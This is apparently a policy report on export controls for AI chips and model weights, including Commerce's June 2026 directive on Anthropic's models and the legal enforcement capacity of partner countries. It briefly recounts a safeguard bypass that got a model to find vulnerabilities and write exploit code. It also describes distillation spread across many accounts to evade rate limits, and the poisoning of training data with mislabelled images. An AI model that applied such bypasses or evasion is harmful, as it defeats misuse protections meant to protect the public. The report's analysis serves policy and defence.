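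Software needs a licence if a control list describes it by its technical parameters, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Technology means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach or exceed the performance that puts the item on the list.

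The table applies SIPRI's reasoning to hypothetical items, such as a missile whose infrared seeker uses AI to pick out tanks. A national authority could decide differently, since some states interpret both tests more strictly than others.

| Item | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published algorithm for training image models | No licence | It has countless uses and is already public |
| Unlabelled photographs of traffic | No licence | They do not give the seeker any particular ability |
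| Infrared images of tanks, labelled to train the seeker | Licence | Someone prepared them for this function |
| The trained model inside the seeker | Licence | The company designed it for the missile |
| A general image model sold to all comers | Usually no licence | The developer designed it for a wide market |

The more work someone puts into selecting and labelling data for a purpose, the easier it is to show what the data is for. SIPRI notes that many arms makers build their own data sets, which helps officials identify their purpose. Controls are weakest for off-the-shelf models, because a weapons maker can adapt one and states could not license every such model without disrupting ordinary trade. Catch-all controls cover some of these cases because they also apply to unlisted items. They require a licence if the item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or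 to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

Both tests generally exempt anything in the public domain, so a developer can usually take a model out of the controls by publishing its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. US government evaluators judged it about equal to an American model released six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A control on closed American weights can therefore protect a lead of several months at most.

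Officials also rarely see these exports happen. Unlike a shipment of servers, a folder that a researcher shares with a colleague abroad generates no customs declaration, only an entry in the employer's log. SIPRI says enforcement has to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics, and that some researchers may not know they are exporters. It recommends that states publish which uses of AI trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and that their control lists use measurable parameters to define sensitive systems such as facial recognition.

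### The American control on closed weights

In January 2025, the United States tried a measurable parameter, the number of operations used in training. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of advanced closed models to the control list under ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is an item's code on the American list.) The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Reaching that threshold would take 35,000 H100s about 100 days, assuming as before that chips run at a third of their peak speed. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but expected some to do so soon.

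Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out the exemptions. The entry did not cover published weights, or any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. The threshold would therefore in effect rise whenever someone published a larger model, since restricting a model weaker than one anybody can download would achieve little. Companies could also adapt a published model and keep the result closed without needing a licence, provided the extra training did not exceed 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the original training operations, whichever was higher. For a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁵.

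Sending covered weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial for most destinations outside a list of close allies. The entry also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia GPUs would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to Chile.

Cloud companies also had duties under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which warned that weights, "due to their digital nature", were likely to cross borders. A provider that helped train a covered model for a company based outside the close allies was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to. A provider that did neither risked becoming an accomplice to any resulting violation.

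None of this operated in practice, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Pillsbury, discussing a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, noted that the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the American list's entry for model weights, including its reach over foreign-trained weights. BIS can still use the general tests, or write to an individual company to say that it needs a licence.

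### The June 2026 directive

Commerce wrote such a letter five months before the entry disappeared. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was for general customers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

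The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later tested several weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had responded recklessly to the problem. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but they cannot show that the next one would be as harmless.

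The directive took effect as soon as it arrived, at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Ohio, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Continuing to serve American businesses would also have been unsafe, because their staff may include foreigners.

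Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, extended the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for foreign partners.

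Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military-intelligence use a factual basis, but there is no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in every country. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

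Their dispute is about whether answering a question exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. The user receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce would probably reply that a rival who collects enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability. The essay compares the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet US rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is weaker if copying a model from its answers is easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories copy models this way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill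 Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

The November rule on remote access avoids some of this difficulty because it formally licenses the movement of chips. Nothing comparable exists for models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Acting this quickly lets a government respond to a dangerous model within hours, but the company and its customers get no warning and no published standard to meet. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how easily an attacker can use them and how easy they are to find.

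### Encrypted weights and attested machines

A developer may want its model to run in a foreign data centre, for speed or because the customer insists. It can send the weights encrypted and keep the key until the machine proves what it is through attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and software.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the package so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and sends it to the data centre.
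2. When the machine starts, the protected part of its processor creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public one in its attestation report.
3. The developer's key server checks the report. It expects a genuine chip, approved firmware, memory protection switched on and the exact program that the developer has approved for running the model.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the machine's temporary public key and sends it.
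5. Only the protected part of the processor can decrypt that message. It unlocks the weights inside protected memory, where the data centre's administrator cannot read them.

Without the second step, an attacker could forward a genuine machine's report and have the weights key sent to another computer. Because the report contains the temporary public key, no other computer can use the reply.

The scheme also lets the developer withdraw access. If a data centre changes hands, the developer can refuse its next request for the key, and the model will not start again after a shutdown. A machine that already has the key can keep running until it is shut down, unless the approved program contains its own time limit.

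Key release does not control who uses the model, so an approved machine will process queries from banned and permitted customers alike. The approved program must also be free of faults that would let someone extract the weights through it, since attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe.

Other methods avoid trusting the chip, but they take more computation or protect less. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a position paper by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues from the French defence company Thales, compares them. Fully homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted data, so the weights never appear in readable form, but it is so slow that it suits only small, simple models. Obfuscation, which scrambles a model's structure, takes less computation but is weaker. The paper describes protected hardware as more mature than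 homomorphic encryption, but it makes the user dependent on particular chip vendors and is open to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

### Access tiers and distillation

Locking a model's weights gives little protection if anyone can query the model without limit, so developers offer different versions to different customers. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, while approved defenders can send the same request to Mythos 5. In June, OpenAI similarly limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

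Access tiers let a supplier sell widely without giving every customer the riskiest abilities. They also make the supplier rely more on identity checks, which Anthropic could not manage in June. A supplier can realistically vet a few hundred organisations and ask each to control its own staff, but vetting millions of individual users would require passports or similar identification.

Distillation is harder to stop this way because each question may be harmless. The copier sends the stronger model many varied questions, records the answers and trains a smaller model to give similar ones. Suppose a laboratory wants a million answers and the developer allows each account 1,000 a day. One account would need nearly three years, but 200 accounts would finish in five days. A limit on each account is useful only if the developer can tell that the 200 belong together, perhaps from shared payment details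 or similar questions. A reseller can hide this connection, because the developer sees only the reseller's account.

Addad and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal patterns of questions and revealing less in each answer. For example, a developer can return only the text and withhold the probabilities the model assigned to other possible words, because a copy trained on them would learn more from each question. Both measures affect honest customers too, since a busy customer service application also sends huge numbers of varied questions, and some researchers need the probabilities.

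Watermarking helps a developer identify a copy of its model after it has been taken. The developer trains the model to give an odd, secret response to a particular input, or hides a signature in the weights. If a suspect model contains the mark, the developer has evidence of where it came from. This could support a lawsuit or a case for sanctions, but it does not recover the copy. Thales, which promotes watermarking products, describes the marks as surviving retraining. A thief who takes the weights file would probably copy the mark too, but a laboratory that only collects the model's answers to train its own might not.

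### Keeping customers' data apart

A supplier doesn't want the customer to copy its model, and a customer such as a hospital or ministry doesn't want the supplier, or the supplier's government, to read its records. Data-residency laws also require some customers to keep data in their own country. Suppliers usually start by encrypting each customer's data under a separate key and limiting each employee's access by role and clearance. The customer can also hold the key to its own data and release that key only to a machine running a program the customer has approved.

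Training one shared model on data from several customers makes that data harder to keep separate, because the weights may retain traces of what each customer contributed. Addad and colleagues describe three attacks. An attacker can try to reconstruct training examples from the model's answers, test whether a particular record was in the training set, or infer general properties of the data. The risk is practical, since a Thales team reconstructed confidential training data from a model in a 2023 challenge. The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate copy of the model, trained on no other customer's data.

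Where customers do want to pool their data, the supplier can add random noise during training. Differential privacy makes the protection measurable. For any two data sets that differ in one record, and any possible result,

probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it.

With ε at 0.1, one record can change the odds of any result by about 10 per cent at most, so an attacker learns almost nothing about it. At ε = 5, one record can change the odds by a factor of up to nearly 150, so the guarantee is much weaker. Adding more noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate. Addad and colleagues recommend removing sensitive or unusual records first, because turning these guarantees into a realistic estimate of leakage is still a research problem.

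Separation also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this hurts it with customers. A supplier that could read no customer data would satisfy the most cautious ministry, but it would be much less likely to notice a distillation campaign or a cyberattack.

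### Exported military models

Training a target-recognition model on data from real operations improves it, but that data may reveal where forces were and how good their sensors are. Addad and colleagues propose that arms exporters supply a separate version trained on less sensitive data and let the buyer improve it.

Suppose France allows a supplier to sell Brazil a camera system that recognises drones. Under the Thales scheme, there could be six versions of the model.

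| Version | Additional training data | Who sees that data |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Supplier's own images | Supplier |
| French | French operational data, without the most sensitive | France and supplier |
| French, private | Data France will not share | France |
| Export | A subset that France has released for export | France and supplier |
| Brazilian | Brazilian data shared with the supplier | Brazil and supplier |
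| Brazilian, private | Data Brazil will not share | Brazil |

Before using the French data, the supplier removes details that do not help the model recognise drones but could reveal other things, such as mission times, locations and sensor specifications. The authorities should also keep their decisions on the data and the model consistent. A trained model contains what it learned from its data, so if France has approved the model for export, it can often approve the data strictly needed to train it. More importantly for secrecy, if a data set is too sensitive to hand to Brazil, encrypting the model trained on it may not be enough to protect the data.

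For the private Brazilian version, the supplier provides training software that runs on Brazil's own computers without an internet connection. When the system misses a new type of drone, Brazilian staff label fresh images, retrain the model, test it and install it. If the new model performs worse, they return to the previous version. The supplier's updates arrive as signed packages on physical media, so Brazil does not have to connect the system to a foreign network.

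Local retraining gives Brazil much of the independence it wants, but France can no longer tell what the model can do. For example, Brazil could train it to recognise other targets. The Thales scheme includes software limits, such as a permitted area or rules of engagement, and a safe mode if the system goes outside them. France could also require the system to reject any model that the supplier has not signed, but then Brazil could not install its private version without showing it to the supplier. Addad and colleagues leave such choices to security agreements and export licences. They describe Thales's tools for this work but give no field results for the whole scheme.

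Both countries may also want to share what they learn. In federated learning, each side trains on its own data and sends only its corrections to the weights, which a server combines. The corrections can leak information, so the participants encrypt them or add noise. Brazil could also let the supplier train the French model on some Brazilian images. That would help the French system recognise unfamiliar drones, but it would give a hostile insider in Brazil a way to tamper with the model. A few mislabelled images could train it to ignore a drone carrying a certain marking. Thales says its SaferLearn software measures the quality of each contribution and can detect such poisoning early in training.

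## Matching supply to a partner country's law

Some analysts and officials think that what a country receives should depend on what its own authorities can enforce. A chip can report its location and an auditor can count servers, but only the government of the country where the chips are can search a warehouse, seize its contents and arrest the owner. BIS can refuse the next shipment, fine companies that still need American business, and add others to its Entity List, whose members need a licence for American goods, but it has to ask Malaysia to recover a diverted server in Johor.

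CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues against relying on the chip itself, because a chip's location does not identify its user. The paper recommends posting more BIS staff with foreign governments, signing data-sharing agreements, and running joint investigations with customs authorities in diversion hubs such as the UAE, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

The policy also gives governments a reason to improve their laws. Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country, after allegations of smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 12 November 2026, while Malaysia waited for new American controls, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Malaysia probably acted more from fear of losing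 supply than from hope of extra chips.

### The parts of legal capacity

Legal capacity is a country's ability, in law and in practice, to control re-exports, conduct inspections, investigate and punish violations, and cooperate with the supplier. A single score would be hard to defend, because a country can have strict statutes and never use them. Officials can instead break capacity into specific questions and look up the answers.

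| Part | What an official could check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-export law | Does sending AI chips abroad need a permit, and does the law cover renting them to foreigners? | A shipment to China breaks no local law |
| Inspection and seizure | Can police or customs enter a data centre and hold servers without the operator's consent? | The servers leave while lawyers argue |
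| Penalties | How many people and companies have courts punished, and how severely? | Fines become a cost of doing business |
| Ownership records | Can the state name whoever ultimately controls a company? | A Chinese group's subsidiary passes as a local start-up |
| Cooperation | Do the two countries' agencies answer each other's requests? | Each side holds half the evidence |
| Courts | Will judges enforce an audit clause against a local firm, and protect customers' data? | The operator turns auditors away, or customers stay away |

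A penalty deters only if courts impose it. Suppose a reseller can make $5 million by diverting a $50 million shipment, and the law allows a fine of twice the shipment's value, as American law does. A $100 million fine makes diversion unprofitable on average once the chance of being fined passes 5 per cent. If customs officers catch one such shipment in five and prosecutors win one case in ten, the chance is only 2 per cent. The expected fine is then $2 million, which leaves the reseller $3 million ahead on average. Doubling the maximum fine would still leave the reseller $1 million ahead, while winning three cases in ten would make diversion unprofitable. A country's court record is therefore a better guide to deterrence than the maximum fine in its statute.

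Ownership records matter because American chip rules depend on the buyer's parent company. In May 2026, BIS restated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. The guidance suggested that the best American chips might have been reaching such subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). A company register that named only local directors would not have shown that these subsidiaries had Chinese parents.

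Courts matter because much of the control over a data centre is contractual. Katten advises owners and lenders to ban resale and use by restricted companies in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit a customer, suspend its service or end the contract. How well these clauses work depends on the court that would hear a dispute. Courts must also protect customers' confidential information. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), an analyst at MBSB Research says most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants a confidential channel through which the authorities can identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

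### How American rules sort countries

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Groups A:1 to A:4 largely follow the membership of four international arrangements on conventional arms and dual-use goods, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Group A:5 contains the partners that qualify for the most generous license exceptions. Group D sorts countries by the type of concern they raise, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for U.S. arms embargoes.

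Membership in an export control arrangement is at least indirect evidence of a country's legal capacity to control exports, because members have agreed to common control lists and usually have a law to apply them. US Country Groups A:5 and D:5 mostly reflect how the US government regards a country.

Since October 2023, BIS has used the groups to decide which destinations need a licence for advanced chips. The original list covered countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for favoured partners. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists these countries, which included Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Pakistan and the UAE. The Diffusion Rule had replaced this approach with worldwide tiers, and the November 2026 rule restored it and added five countries by name. The table combines the review policies in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final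 Rule* (2026) with Greenberg Traurig's account of the five added countries.

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners in A:5, apart from the UAE | Not because of the destination | Does not apply |
| UAE | Needed, except for approved entities | Presumption of approval |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam on the 2023 list | Needed | Presumption of approval |
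| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Needed, except for recipients with a US headquarters or parent | Case by case |
| Macau and D:5 countries, including China | Needed | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some weaker chips |

The new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies in every row.

For the five, BIS weighs how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. This is the part of the chip rules closest to the capacity view, because it makes a foreign government's law a factor in a private company's application. A Malaysian bank with a clean record could wait longer for its servers because of how Malaysian customs officers act in other cases. BIS has not published how it measures either factor.

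BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Greenberg Traurig lists possible consequences, including import restrictions on the country, wider licence requirements and a downgrade of its export control status. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, by contrast, makes the host country's law largely irrelevant. Suppose Amazon and YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that rents out Nvidia chips, each want 5,000 GPUs for neighbouring sites in Johor. YTL's supplier needs a licence, while Amazon's supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The first reports were due on 1 December (Dechert, *New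 AI Export Controls*, 2026).

American courts can reach Amazon wherever its servers are, so BIS can punish the company for its decisions in Malaysia without relying on Malaysian courts. That reach helps less when a contractor steals a rack, because the Malaysian police would still have to find it. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier market, in which local operators face strict licensing while American cloud companies do not. Singapore has asked the United States about "trusted access" for its own companies.

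### The UAE's promotion

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from the groups for chemical, biological and missile concerns into Group A:5. An A:5 country would normally be free of the licence requirement for chips. BIS wrote special provisions to keep the requirement for the UAE, and then exempted a list of approved recipients, which the Federal Register rule divides into three kinds:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces. Their contractors and state-owned companies do not qualify automatically.
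- **G42 and its cloud company Core42**, for chips only.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. They can also receive other controlled equipment without a licence, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre.

Anyone else in the UAE must get a licence or ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide each request, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that is not on the list.

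The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies, a deadline the American companies do not have. If it expires, they must apply again. According to EnterpriseAM, a business news service, American export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know how the two companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or BIS might want an American company to buy a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had discussed such a sale in exploratory talks.

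The clause resembles the exemption for US-headquartered recipients elsewhere, since an American G42 would have to answer to American courts, but BIS gave no reason for it. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want a checkpoint in case chips leak to China, leverage in the wider economic relationship, or a stake in the company. An American G42 would also find it harder to sell governments computing power beyond the reach of US law, which is part of its appeal to customers.

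BIS explained the promotion mainly by the two countries' relationship. It cited the UAE's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, its role in Operation Epic Fury against Iran, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and noted that a BIS export control officer works there with the local authorities. BIS cited no Emirati prosecution or seizure to support these last two points, which concern the UAE's capacity to control trade.

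### Laws and prosecutions in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore's law does not enforce the American chip rules, though Singapore has published far more about its chip cases than BIS published about the UAE's enforcement. Its strategic goods law dates from 2002 and targets items that could help make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The control list draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list and the European Union's dual-use list, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. After several countries had adopted their own controls on AI chips, Singapore Customs reminded traders in its April *Joint Advisory* (2025) that the regime follows multilateral controls. So sending an H100 from Singapore to China breaks American rules, but it breaks Singapore's strategic goods law only if those shared lists cover the chip or the shipment is linked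 to weapons.

Prosecutors have relied on fraud law instead. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A fourth man allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company he controlled would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

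These charges began in February 2025, and by mid-November 2026 the government had announced no convictions. Because fraud law punishes the lie told to the supplier, a company that bought servers honestly for its own use and sold them to a Chinese buyer two years later would be much harder to charge. American law covers such a sale as a re-export or in-country transfer.

Cooperation has been difficult in both directions. Singapore's police needed foreign records to learn whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia had gone elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In July 2025 they told US authorities that Supermicro, the American supplier, was giving them limited cooperation. They have asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025 and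 say they have received little. On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that Singapore would not enforce America's controls but was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. If the two sides agree on one, it could add to Singapore's capacity without changing its control list.

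Malaysia's law covers chips leaving the country more directly, through the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and the newer permit requirement for exports, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. Importing the chips requires no licence, so the state has had no complete record to compare with what leaves. Data centres do not have to identify their customers, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia seems to have asked for more than the state did, since it requires its cloud partners to collect some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

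The planned disclosure rules will cover only GPUs subject to American controls. When Johari described them, his ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. The government expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, but operators that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale need their American licences by mid-February, so many will have to answer BIS's questions before Malaysian law obliges them to ask their own customers. Some may be unable to answer, because the operator of a colocation site provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines and may not know who uses them.

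Malaysia has produced fewer results than Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for suspected diversion, but Johari said on 10 November that its Malaysian arm was not, because there was no credible evidence or foreign request. Three days later his ministry was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that by 18 November the ministry was investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. A week later the government promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. None of these statements mentions a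 charge. Waiting for a formal foreign request is a weak way to police a transit hub, because the exporting country often does not know when goods have left the hub.

Because Taiwan makes the chips, a front company can order them directly from the factory instead of smuggling them. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company this way, according to CSIS. Taiwan licenses exports of strategic high-tech goods under its Foreign Trade Act, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of foreign companies that exporters need a permit to supply.

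American rules nonetheless give Taiwan an advantage that the five listed countries lack. Under the November rule, chip factories need a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere unless BIS recognises the designer. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Taiwan can qualify as "authorized", as can those from A:1 and A:5 countries. Designers from Israel cannot, and must already have a separate "approved" status to avoid disruption.

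### Custody duties in arms sales

The United States already makes foreign governments accept legal duties for sensitive equipment, in its arms sales. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which administers government-to-government sales, runs a programme called Golden Sentry to check what happens to the weapons afterwards. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring* sets out what a recipient government must agree to:

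1. It will use the equipment only for its intended purpose.
2. It will not hand over ownership or possession to anyone else without prior written consent from the US government.
3. It will protect the equipment about as well as the United States would.
4. It will let American representatives observe how it uses the equipment and give them the information they need.

American officials are responsible for the weapons until ownership passes, and the recipient then takes over on those terms. Sensitive items are subject to enhanced monitoring. Before shipment, the military department sends the serial numbers to a central database, and inspectors certify the storage site. If the site falls short of American standards, the certification must record the extra protection that compensates. Military staff based at the embassy then count the items and assess security every year. For missiles, they also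 check that the recipient government promptly reports each one it fires. The agency can send a team to investigate a suspected breach, and possible violations go to the State Department.

Under a comparable agreement for chips, the Malaysian government would promise that no American AI chip will leave the country without US consent, keep a register of serial numbers and admit inspectors once a year. A breach would become a diplomatic matter, whereas G42's assurances rest mainly on its contract with Microsoft. The agreement would also fill a gap in local staffing, since Malaysia shares a single BIS officer with the rest of its region, while Golden Sentry relies on military staff who work in the partner country.

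Arms buyers, however, are usually ministries that store weapons in a few depots and answer for them directly, while chip buyers are private companies, some of which will sell their business, go bankrupt or replace their machines within a few years. The host government would be promising to control property it does not own. To make that promise honestly, it would first need a domestic law giving it power over those companies.

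The programme's legal standard is also modest, since Congress asks only for "reasonable assurance", to the extent practicable, that recipients are complying. A yearly count can show that a missile is still in its depot and so has not been used. But GPUs can serve a banned customer without moving, so counting them would need to be combined with a duty to keep and disclose customer records.

### An illustration of graded supply

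In a hypothetical example, a middle-income country wants computing power equal to 10,000 H100s for its universities, banks and ministries. The supplier offers four forms of access and moves the country from one to the next as its legal capacity improves.

| Form of supply | Who holds the chips | What the country needs | What the supplier can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The supplier, at home or in a close ally | Company records that identify the real owner of each customer | Close the account the same day |
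| Site run by an American company | The American company, inside the country | Police who investigate theft, permits for chips leaving the country, and courts that respect the operator's property | Stop the service and punish the parent company under American law |
| Locally run, audited site | A local company | All of the above, plus a law on cloud customers, a right of entry for auditors and an agreement to share evidence | Withhold the next batch and ask the government to act |
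| Outright sale | Any local buyer, who may resell | All six parts of legal capacity, including a record of penalties that courts have imposed | Very little without the local government |

When a supplier has fewer ways to control an exported system, the host country has to do more of that work. Remote access requires the least from the host country, but it still depends on a company register that shows who owns each company.

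The move to a locally run site is the hardest, because enforcement shifts from the supplier to the host. The November rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, is only 7.6 per cent of this site, and a single large customer could rent that much. A state that knows only which companies own data centres would miss that customer, so the law has to give it access to the operators' customer lists.

Delivering the chips in batches would limit the damage from a mistake. If the supplier sends 2,000 chips at a time and requires a clean audit and evidence of working enforcement before each new batch, a government that stops cooperating after the second delivery has at most 4,000 chips. But batching would also slow delivery. With six months between batches, the fifth would arrive two years after the first, by which time newer chips would be on sale and the country might have found another supplier.

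American policy can apply several of these forms to a country at once, rather than moving it through them in order. In Malaysia, American companies can build sites without a licence, while a local operator or buyer needs one. Three of the forms apply in the UAE, where eight American companies can bring in chips freely, G42 can do so until April, and the Emirati armed forces can buy chips outright. The armed forces have the freest terms of any Emirati buyer, although BIS cited no evidence of their record of safeguarding chips.

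### Whether capacity or alliance decides

Enforcement capacity does not seem to decide who receives chips, since the UAE has better terms than Singapore even though Singapore appears to enforce its controls better. Singapore has charged four people and four companies and publishes the details, but BIS lists it as a diversion risk. The UAE has moved into the most favoured group, although CSIS had named it among the main diversion hubs, alongside Malaysia. BIS also starts from a presumption of approval for Vietnam and Pakistan, if they are still in the groups they were in three years ago, and it is hard to argue that either enforces export controls better than Singapore.

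BIS could answer that it considers coordination as well as statutes, and that Singapore openly declines to enforce American controls. It is fair to distinguish a country's ability to enforce controls from its willingness to do so. But Singapore says American agencies gave it little help with its own investigation, so weak coordination cannot be held against Singapore alone.

Alliances with the United States do not explain the pattern well either. Thailand is a US treaty ally and is on the list of five. Israel is one of America's closest military partners, yet its chip designers have a harder time under the November rule than those in Taiwan, which has no formal defence treaty with the United States.

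Trade volume explains more of the list, though not Brazil's inclusion. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had all become top-ten importers of AI chips, so a leak there matters far more than one in a country that buys a few hundred. Good ports, reliable electricity and predictable courts attract both data centres and smugglers, which may be why some fairly capable states look risky.

Commercial and military ties seem to explain the UAE's promotion better than its enforcement record does. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE also has leverage through G42's American investors and its stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Doubts about enforcement still affected the terms. BIS lets chips go to any company in other A:5 countries, but for the UAE it kept the licence requirement, published a list of approved recipients and set an expiry date for G42's approval. Relations with Washington therefore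 seem to have decided that the UAE would get large numbers of chips, while its enforcement capacity had more influence on who in the country may hold them.

BIS, the licensing agency, may also have had less say than the rules suggest. According to Katten, BIS said the November rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule appeared eight days after Megaspeed made headlines, and four of the seven companies the United States blacklisted a week later were in Malaysia or Thailand.

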